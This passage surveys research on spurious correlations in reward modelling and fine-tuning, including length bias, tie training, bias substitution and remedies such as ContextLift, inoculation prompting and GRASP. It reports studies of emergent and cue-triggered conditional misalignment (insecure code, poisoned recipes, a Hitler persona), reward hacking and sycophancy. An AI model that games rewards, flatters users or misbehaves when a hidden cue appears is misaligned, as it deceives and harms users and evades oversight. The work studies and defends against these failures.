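If a reward model relies on length, reinforcement learning can make a language model's responses longer. When Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on WebGPT, its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Increases in reward among responses of similar length accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

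They also replaced the learned reward with a rule that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, close to the 58% achieved with the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may be biased toward longer responses.

### Two ways to learn a spurious weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses when preference training puts weight on spurious features. It uses a log-linear model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(w · φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of features and training changes only their weights w. In this model, DPO becomes logistic regression on the differences in features between the preferred and rejected responses. If the margins are also small, the equations have an exact solution.

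For one core feature (quality) and one spurious feature (length), the weight on length is

w_s = (2/β) · (a·m_s − b·m_c)/(ad − b²).

Each difference is the preferred response's value minus the rejected response's value. The average differences in quality and length are m_c and m_s, the average squared differences are a and d, and the average product of the two differences is b.

The term a·m_s is the mean bias, which arises when preferred responses are longer on average. The term −b·m_c, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, arises when differences in length are correlated with differences in quality. It can produce a spurious weight even if preferred and rejected responses are equally long on average.

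The two terms cancel, leaving zero weight on length, if the difference in length is a fixed multiple of the difference in quality plus unrelated noise. In this linear setting, length therefore gets weight only if it helps predict the winner once quality is taken into account. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is nonzero "generically", meaning except when the terms cancel exactly.

More data of the same kind does not help, because the formula contains only averages, and a larger sample gives more precise estimates of these averages without changing their true values. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance on new data into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part due to the shift between training and use, which does not shrink.

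### Training on ties

One proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. A coin flip decides which response in each pair to label as preferred. The loss function stays the same.

Suppose two replies give the same correct advice, but one also flatters the user, and the model scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. The replies are equally good, so this margin comes entirely from the spurious feature. If the coin flip labels the flattering reply as preferred, the loss is −log σ(2) = 0.13. If it labels the plain one as preferred, the loss is −log σ(−2) = 2.13. The average is 1.13, while a model that scored both replies equally would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, whichever reply was labelled as preferred.

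The two labels also push with different strength. The label that agrees with the model raises the margin with a force of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12, and the label that disagrees lowers it with a force of 0.88. On average, the margin falls with a force of (0.88 − 0.12)/2 = 0.38. In general, the average loss and its slope are

ℓ(m) = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)] and dℓ/dm = ½ tanh(m/2).

The slope is zero only when m = 0, so training pushes the model towards preferring neither reply. The replies are equal in quality, so the model can reach that point only by reducing its weight on flattery.

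In the formula for w_s, ties increase d, the average squared length difference, relative to the other quantities. The next table applies the formula to an invented case with m_c = m_s = 0.1, a = d = 1 and b = 0.2, where the average squared length difference among the ties is 3. Weights are in units of 2/β.

| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.083 | 0.083 |
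| Ordinary pairs, balanced so that m_s = 0 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| 25% ties | 0.092 | 0.041 |
| 50% ties | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| 75% ties | 0.098 | 0.008 |

Ties shrink the weight on length towards zero and slightly raise the weight on quality. In this example, balancing the average length removes the mean bias but leaves the leakage, so the model learns to penalise length. Some ordinary pairs are always necessary, because ties carry no information about which responses are better.

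### Results for a small network and a hotel recommender

Moya and colleagues first confirmed the formulas in linear models. They then trained a small neural network on features that a random nonlinear function had scrambled, so that the network could not simply reweight core and spurious features. Its accuracy on a reversed test stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. The network was still 45 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with the right answer than when they opposed it, down from 70 points without ties.

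In the third experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two hotels. The core features included price, distance and rating. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and several other fields were spurious, but in training they were almost perfectly correlated with the hotel's true value. Moya and colleagues used pairs of hotels with nearly equal value as ties, and called a tie "informative" if the two hotels also differed greatly in the spurious fields.

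| Training data | In-distribution test | Suppressed test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties saw more data than the one trained without them, but the two kinds of tie added equal amounts. The ten-point difference on the reversed test between the models trained with each kind therefore comes from which pairs were added. The drop from 92% to 83% on the suppressed test suggests that the model with informative ties still used the spurious fields. If it ignored them and the hotels were otherwise comparable, its accuracy should be about the same on all three tests.

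The proofs assume fixed features, small margins and preferences that depend only on core features. Neither the small network nor Llama satisfies the first two assumptions, so the experimental results for these models support the general idea rather than the exact formulas. All the experiments used artificial data in which the researchers knew the true value of every option. Without that knowledge, someone has to find responses of equal value, and Moya and colleagues say doing this at scale is an open problem.

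### Is changing the dataset cheating?

One critic of tie training objected that it seems like cheating, because it weakens a spurious correlation in the data so that the model doesn't learn it. The critic asked how this would help when the spurious feature is "looks good to a fallible human judge" and the core feature is "is good".

The researchers replied that tie training is an especially easy way to change the data. Developers could instead collect pairs in which the better response looks worse, but only for features they can name and measure. A tie reduces the weight on any spurious feature that differs between its two responses, including features nobody has thought of, because the random labels break the correlation. For the critic's example, a developer would collect responses that are equally good but differ in how impressive they are.

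The reply answers the charge of cheating better than it answers the example. If the same fallible judge decides which responses are equally good, the tied responses will look equally good to that judge but may not be. The critic suggested using a more careful judge to find the ties. The researchers agreed that training could then reduce reliance on features that fool the hasty judge, but not on features that fool the careful one. They see tie training as a remedy for models that learn spurious correlations from correct preferences, and it does not correct mistaken preferences.

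### Selecting the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, as the slope ½ tanh(m/2) shows. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to get more from a small number of ties:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Make candidate ties by changing the spurious features of preferred responses.
3. Calculate the model's margin on each candidate.
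4. Keep the ties with the largest margins, in either direction.
5. Train a new model on the ordinary pairs and these ties.

They also tried a more compute-intensive method that estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. In a linear model, it correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties, including some that increased reliance. This can happen when reducing the weight on one spurious feature raises the weight on another.

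The method that needs fewer resources usually did about as well. On a version of the hotel task, 500 ties with large margins gave 92.1% accuracy on the reversed test, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the model had to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. The safe response usually contained more copies of an emoji than the unsafe one in training, and fewer in the test. 500 selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for random ones. The advantage shrank as the selected set approached the full pool, at which point both methods use the same ties.

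The ties in these tests were made by editing known spurious features, so the tests did not test the claim that ties work on features nobody has identified. Selecting by margin could also be risky if some candidates are not ties. When an edit accidentally makes a response worse, a good model will give the pair a large margin, so the method will favour that pair and train the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

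### Generating better, worse and irrelevant answers

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind and others, tries to avoid naming the spurious features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model list the attributes that make a response good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and use them to make two kinds of pair:

- **Causal augmentations.** The language model makes a good response worse, or a poor one better, in a single attribute. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
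- **Neutral augmentations.** Two responses to one question appear under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair counts as a tie, whatever the length or style of the responses.

The neutral pairs use the same loss as the worked example above. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the generated pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds responses written for other prompts. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. These are the results for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two responses directly:

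| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's across six combinations of base model and reward model type. It gained most on safety and reasoning, but did worse than RRM on chat in five of the six combinations and on hard chat in three.

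RewardBench does not isolate spurious features, so Crome may score higher because it recognises good responses better. reWordBench is a more direct test that changes the inputs in ways that preserve their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than its RewardBench score, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM. Most of Crome's lead on altered inputs therefore reflects higher general accuracy, with only a small improvement in robustness.

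Reward models trained with any of the neutral augmentations were more robust than one trained with causal augmentations alone. Neutral pairs with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best neutral pairs came from rewriting the rejected response to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its own style.

### Teaching a reward model to dislike a feature

In a more targeted approach, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon or flattery. They then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature and kept the original preference, so every new pair is a counterexample in which the response with the feature is rejected. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, also uses generated pairs to separate length from content quality.

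Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less. Ties teach a model to ignore a feature, but pairs in which the response with the feature always loses teach it to penalise the feature. Such pairs are therefore safest when a developer has already checked that the model favours the feature too much.

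### Balancing preferences by length

Subsampling can also remove the correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by how much longer or shorter the preferred response was, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the surplus. The next table shows the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt.

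| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length correlation before | Length correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Accuracy fell by seven to nine points on all three datasets. Part of this loss is misleading, because preferring longer responses raises accuracy on an unbalanced test set. In the test data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), for example, the longer response was preferred in 58% of pairs, so a reward model that stops using length will lose accuracy there even if it judges content as well as before. But on WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, so it had learned little about content.

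On RLCD, the reward still rose with length after balancing. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models had low confidence on most training pairs and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. A few easy pairs may therefore have a large influence. On the other two datasets, the correlation between reward and length became slightly negative, which the leakage term could help explain.

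The effect on the language model also varied. On Stack, reinforcement learning with the balanced reward produced responses that averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for standard training, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, the judges preferred the responses from balanced training only 44% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also augmented the data with pairs in which the preferred response answered the prompt and the rejected one answered a different prompt. Although this did not target length, it lowered the length correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy on any of the three datasets.

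Longer responses are also sometimes better. A proof or a set of instructions may need many steps, and a reward model that penalises all added length will undervalue a complete response. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier corrections for length made reward models less accurate by neglecting its legitimate influence on quality.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found signs of overcorrection in recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity. They paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones, which came in a short version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. An older reward model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several of the newest models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes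 preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

### When another bias takes over

Correcting for one spurious feature can also make a model rely on another, as happened when image classifiers learned to ignore one of several. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in RLHF in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response, with four training runs each for λ = 0, 4 and 8.

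| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

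Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favour confident responses anyway. The experiment does not distinguish this from the simpler possibility that shorter responses leave the model less room to work out an answer. It also changed the reward directly rather than the preference data. A reward model trained on length-balanced pairs could create similar pressure, but the experiment did not test one.

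A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no significant effect on flattery.

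Substitution, where a correction shifts the bias to another feature, is hard to detect because most evaluations score a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning moves the language model towards responses that may be missing from the set. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a correction that works, one that shifts the bias and one that makes responses worse can all get the same scores on a fixed set, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in it.

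They then retested a published correction that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four recent reward models then penalised length, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. The pooled figure did not show this because it mixed differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt.

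Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then measuring the responses' quality, length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. Tie training may be less prone to substitution because one tie can vary many features at once. The hotel experiments do not settle this, because their reversed tests flipped the spurious fields together and so could not show whether the model had come to rely less on some fields and more on others.

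## Mixing data when fine-tuning language models

Developers usually assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes. The prompts in a dataset tend to share incidental features, such as vocabulary or phrasing. If a phrasing occurs in only one dataset, it predicts the behaviour taught there, and the model may learn to respond to the phrasing instead of the request.

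Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced a case of this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to push back when users are wrong. Around 250 of these prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the correct reply is that he didn't. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. Murray and colleagues then trained models with varying numbers of these false questions and of true ones answered correctly. Removing false questions and adding true ones each made the models less likely to reject true claims, and the models still rejected over 90% of false ones. Both remedies depended on first finding the phrasing responsible.

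In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a correlation of this kind by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models to complete facts, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The 7-billion-parameter model was 92% accurate when a fact came in its usual pattern and 51% accurate when it came in a pattern from another subject area. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% and 40%. The sentences indicated only that two things were related, not how, so the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact to supply. Clearer questions might have produced a smaller drop.

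### Emergent and conditional misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes a model misbehave in other ways and in unrelated contexts. In the original 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

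One possible remedy for harmful examples in fine-tuning data is to mix in benign ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on such mixtures look safe on standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the harmful data.

For one experiment, they generated recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and ordinary recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in a standard version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions at any of the three percentages. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and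 8.7% of the time when told the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The test used the same kind of open-ended questions, with or without an instruction before the conversation (a system prompt) to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
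|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Even a small amount of benign data made the models look safe on the standard questions. But cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points. Models still gave some misaligned answers under that prompt when only 5% of their fine-tuning data was insecure code.

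Dubiński and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the insecure code first and benign conversations afterwards. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, about ten times its rate without the prompt but far below the 22.3% in the table. The order of training therefore mattered a lot, perhaps because later training partly overwrites earlier training.

### Why dilution leaves the correlation in place

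In the mixed data, every coding example has a harmful answer, and none of the benign conversations involve code. Adding more benign conversations lowers the overall share of harmful answers, but the share among coding examples stays at 100%.

Diluting insecure code with benign conversations even creates the correlation. If every training example is insecure code, the context never varies, so it can't predict whether an answer is harmful. Once benign conversations are added, the context perfectly separates harmful answers from good ones. The equivalent in Waterbirds would be to start with only waterbirds on water and then add landbirds on land.

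Mixing in correctly labelled examples that lack a cue can teach a model to use that cue when it would otherwise have ignored it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They fine-tuned the network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this figure to 60.5%. Before the addition, the network could have learned that low digits count as 7, but afterwards only the patch explained the wrong labels. Adding more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure from 9.8% to 6.2%.

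The same thing happened in a language model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, or gaming the criterion used to grade a task. The system prompt in these examples made passing the grading script the model's only goal. Training on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. When they replaced 80% of the training set with the same number of the model's own ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the share under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt it stayed at about 4.5%.

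They explain this with a simple regression model in which a behaviour can become attached either to the task or to the cue. The share of the behaviour that appears when the cue occurs without the task is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of harmful and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the harmful ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attaching the behaviour to the task and to the cue. The cue is assumed to be a minor feature of the prompt, such as a name, so c is much larger than a. With the values they use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 harmful examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples of the same task and 0.76 with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated to the task (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

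The formula doesn't explain why enough harmful examples can sometimes teach the behaviour without any clean data. It also treats unrelated data as having no effect, although in the reward-hacking experiment a general instruction dataset raised misalignment from 6.7% to 9.7%.

These mixtures all lack good answers in the harmful context. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models applied this advice to app users' private data, and the share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce this share, but adding good answers about user privacy reduced it substantially.

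### ContextLift

Good answers about privacy help only if someone knows that privacy is the problem. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data may not even know whether the data is harmful. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, propose a method for this situation. They treat the user's request as the core feature and the surrounding context as the spurious one, and build counterfactual examples by cutting and pasting:

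1. Take the opening sentences of each training prompt, up to the first sentence that contains a request. A simple text rule looks for question marks and phrases such as "can you". Keep openings of 6 to 60 words.
2. Choose general prompts with good answers, equal in number to 10% of the training set.
3. Copy each of these and attach one of the openings, before the prompt in 70% of cases and after it in the rest. Leave the answer unchanged.
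4. Insert the originals and the copies into the training data, one after every five examples, and fine-tune as usual.

In one copy, a user feels overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from the film *Frozen*. It keeps the original answer to the question about Elsa. Nobody has to label an example or name the context.

Mai and Kaczér tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with three sets of 5,400 harmful examples, which gave bad security, legal or medical advice. They compared it with adding the same number of general safety examples without openings:

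| | Harmful answers | Good answers, general safety data | Good answers, ContextLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the harmful context | 5,400 | 0 | 540 |
| Without it | 0 | 1,080 | 540 |

In the test, a sentence about the user's situation came before a general question. For example, a user said they were changing all their company's administrator passwords, then asked how to make a quick buck. The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to these cued questions.

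| Added to the harmful data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| General safety examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half as many, each used twice | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| The same, with everyday openings on the copies | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| The same, with openings from the harmful data (ContextLift) | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The rates count only coherent answers, which inflates the rate in the first row because about 40% of that model's answers to cued questions were incoherent. On questions without a cue, general safety examples had already reduced misalignment from 34–38% to 2–6%, and ContextLift gave similar rates.

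The correlation was still strong after ContextLift, since 91% of examples with the harmful context had harmful answers. Even so, misalignment was four to seven times lower than with general safety data. A rule based on the request can fit all the training examples, including the 540 that a rule based on the context now gets wrong.

In the middle rows of the table, repeating the safety examples had no effect, so the benefit came from the added sentences. Openings taken from everyday conversations provided about three quarters of that benefit, although they had nothing to do with security, law or medicine. Breaking the correlation with the harmful context therefore can't be the whole explanation. The copies may also teach the model to answer the question and disregard whatever situation the user describes first. The remaining failures fit this explanation, since in 74% to 90% of them the model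 responded to the cue instead of the question and gave bad advice on a topic that the user had mentioned only in passing.

Some cued questions could reasonably be read as requests for advice in the harmful domain, and the models were trained to answer such requests badly. On the remaining cued questions, misalignment was 2.5%, 3.3% and 10.6% with ContextLift, and 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4% with general safety examples.

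ContextLift also worked when harmful examples were a minority. Mai and Kaczér mixed 600 harmful examples with 5,400 ordinary conversations and took openings from the whole mixture, so only 31 to 77 of the 600 copies had an opening from a harmful example. With ContextLift, misalignment on cued questions was 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1%, compared with 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3% with general safety examples. On the poisonous recipes, the difference between the two methods depended on the cue. After a sentence about cooking, misalignment was 2.9% with ContextLift and 10.0% with general safety examples, but after a cue about the sea it was 1.7% and 1.8%.

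ContextLift doesn't make harmful training data safe. When users asked for security, legal or medical advice, the models still gave misaligned answers more than 92% of the time, as they did without ContextLift. Mai and Kaczér count this as a success because the method is meant to leave behaviour on the fine-tuned task unchanged. On four harmless tasks, accuracy was at most 1.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

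All the evidence comes from one model, fine-tuned with one share of added examples. The cues were also a known kind of sentence, about the user's situation and in the same domain as the training data. The method covers other triggers, such as an instruction to answer as a Python string, only if the training prompts contain them. Mai and Kaczér could not test that trigger properly because insecure code hardly affected this model. If the prompts have no opening sentences to lift, as in a set of contract clauses they tried, the copies are just duplicates.

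### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps every training example and changes only the instructions. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and removes it when the model is in use. The developer hopes that the model learns to misbehave on request, while its behaviour without the request stays much the same.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious correlation by adding an instruction during training. The model, Llama 3 8B, had to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, they reversed this correlation. The instruction added during training was to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance.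 The best wording of it recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the correlation.

The instruction changed the model's behaviour under shift without changing the correlation in the data. The method needs no group labels, because every training prompt gets the same instruction, but the developer has to know what the spurious feature is. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

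The instruction's wording also matters a lot. In another experiment by Wichers and colleagues, where the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, while "respond as if" was far less effective. They suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. How strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked at 0.90 on the restaurant reviews, but at only 0.57 to 0.69 in three other settings.

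The added instruction can become a cue, since in training it always appears with the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 benign examples. The model said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of the 90 questions. They repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent, but the models named Hitler almost every time when it was present. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. When they trained with a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt did so.

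Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When the test included this instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) combines inoculation with a few counterexamples. The method is for data in which most examples show a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together, such as answers written in French and in capital letters. It adds the inoculation prompt to these examples and pairs a small clean subset, which shows only the wanted behaviour, with varied ordinary prompts. In the main tests, clean examples were 5% of the data, and the method repeated them until they made up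 a quarter of the examples seen in training.

Across six combinations of model and behaviour, models trained this way showed the unwanted behaviour less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with plain inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repetition does not fully explain the improvement, because plain inoculation with the same repeated examples did worse. Unwanted behaviour rose substantially when examples containing it got into the clean subset, but putting the inoculation prompt on clean examples had little effect. Leaving doubtful examples out of the clean subset is therefore safer.

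These results are compatible with those of Clarke and colleagues, who found that clean examples under an ordinary prompt made a model more misaligned when it was tested under the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that their models still misbehaved when asked to. In both studies, the clean examples tied the unwanted behaviour more closely to the request for it, and whether that is acceptable depends on who can write the prompts.

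### Finding the unwanted factor in the weights

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, also leave the data unchanged, but their method, GRASP, doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted behaviour. It uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction ΔW to each of them:

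1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each correction ΔW, find its strongest component. This consists of a direction v in the layer's input and a direction u in its output, such that the correction mainly adds u when it detects v.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that would rebuild this component, replacing g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

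The method stops fine-tuning from adding information along these directions, but it leaves what the original weights already contain there, in case the task requires it.

The strongest component should be the unwanted one if two assumptions hold. The unwanted factor, such as a malicious persona, must push the weights in the same direction in every example and more strongly than the task does. The task must be varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that the overlap between the component they find and the true unwanted factor is at least

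1 − 2m/(s√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows),

where s is the average strength of the unwanted factor, m is the strength of the task's average effect and r is the number of directions over which that effect spreads. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. For example, if the unwanted factor is five times as strong as the task and the task spreads over 16 directions, the overlap with a large dataset is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9.

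In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a small chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. A third model was trained on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and its answers on unrelated political topics also shifted to the right. GRASP more than halved this shift and improved the financial advice.

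If the task is simple or the unwanted factor is weak, the strongest component may be the task itself, and the method would suppress what the developer wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component before removing it, so a person still has to judge whether it is spurious. The misalignment figures come from questions unrelated to the training data. Diluted models also do well on such questions, so a test with cues from the training data would be stronger evidence that the correlation is gone.

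### Consistency training and a learned shortcut

Developers sometimes notice a shortcut only after a model has learned it. They might then try consistency training, which trains a model to give similar answers across repeated attempts or different versions of a prompt. It is easy to apply because the labels are usually the model's own answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave models various faults, including the ambiance shortcut from the restaurant reviews, and then applied seven such methods.

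Five of the methods produce new labels from the model's answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts or asking the model to revise a draft. These methods had no systematic effect on how often the shortcut appeared. It became less frequent in 50% of 173 runs, and each method changed its frequency by less than four percentage points on average.

The other two methods train the model directly to treat a prompt the same way with or without a misleading cue. One matches the model's internal activations on the two versions. It made the shortcut worse by 9.5 points on average and reduced it in only 30% of 20 runs. The other trains the model to give the same answer to both versions, and it reduced the shortcut by 13.2 points on average and in 70% of runs. With so few runs, neither result was statistically significant.

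The label-producing methods had clearer effects on other faults. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, but sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong) fell in only 25% and usually increased. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Choosing among more candidate answers made little difference, so they attribute most of the changes to retraining on the model's own outputs.

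A model that always gives high ratings to reviews mentioning ambiance makes the same mistake on every attempt, so its answers agree and the mistake goes into the new labels. The five methods that produce labels therefore have no reliable source of correctly labelled counterexamples, which may be why they left the shortcut unchanged.

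## Whether the tests show a change in extrapolation

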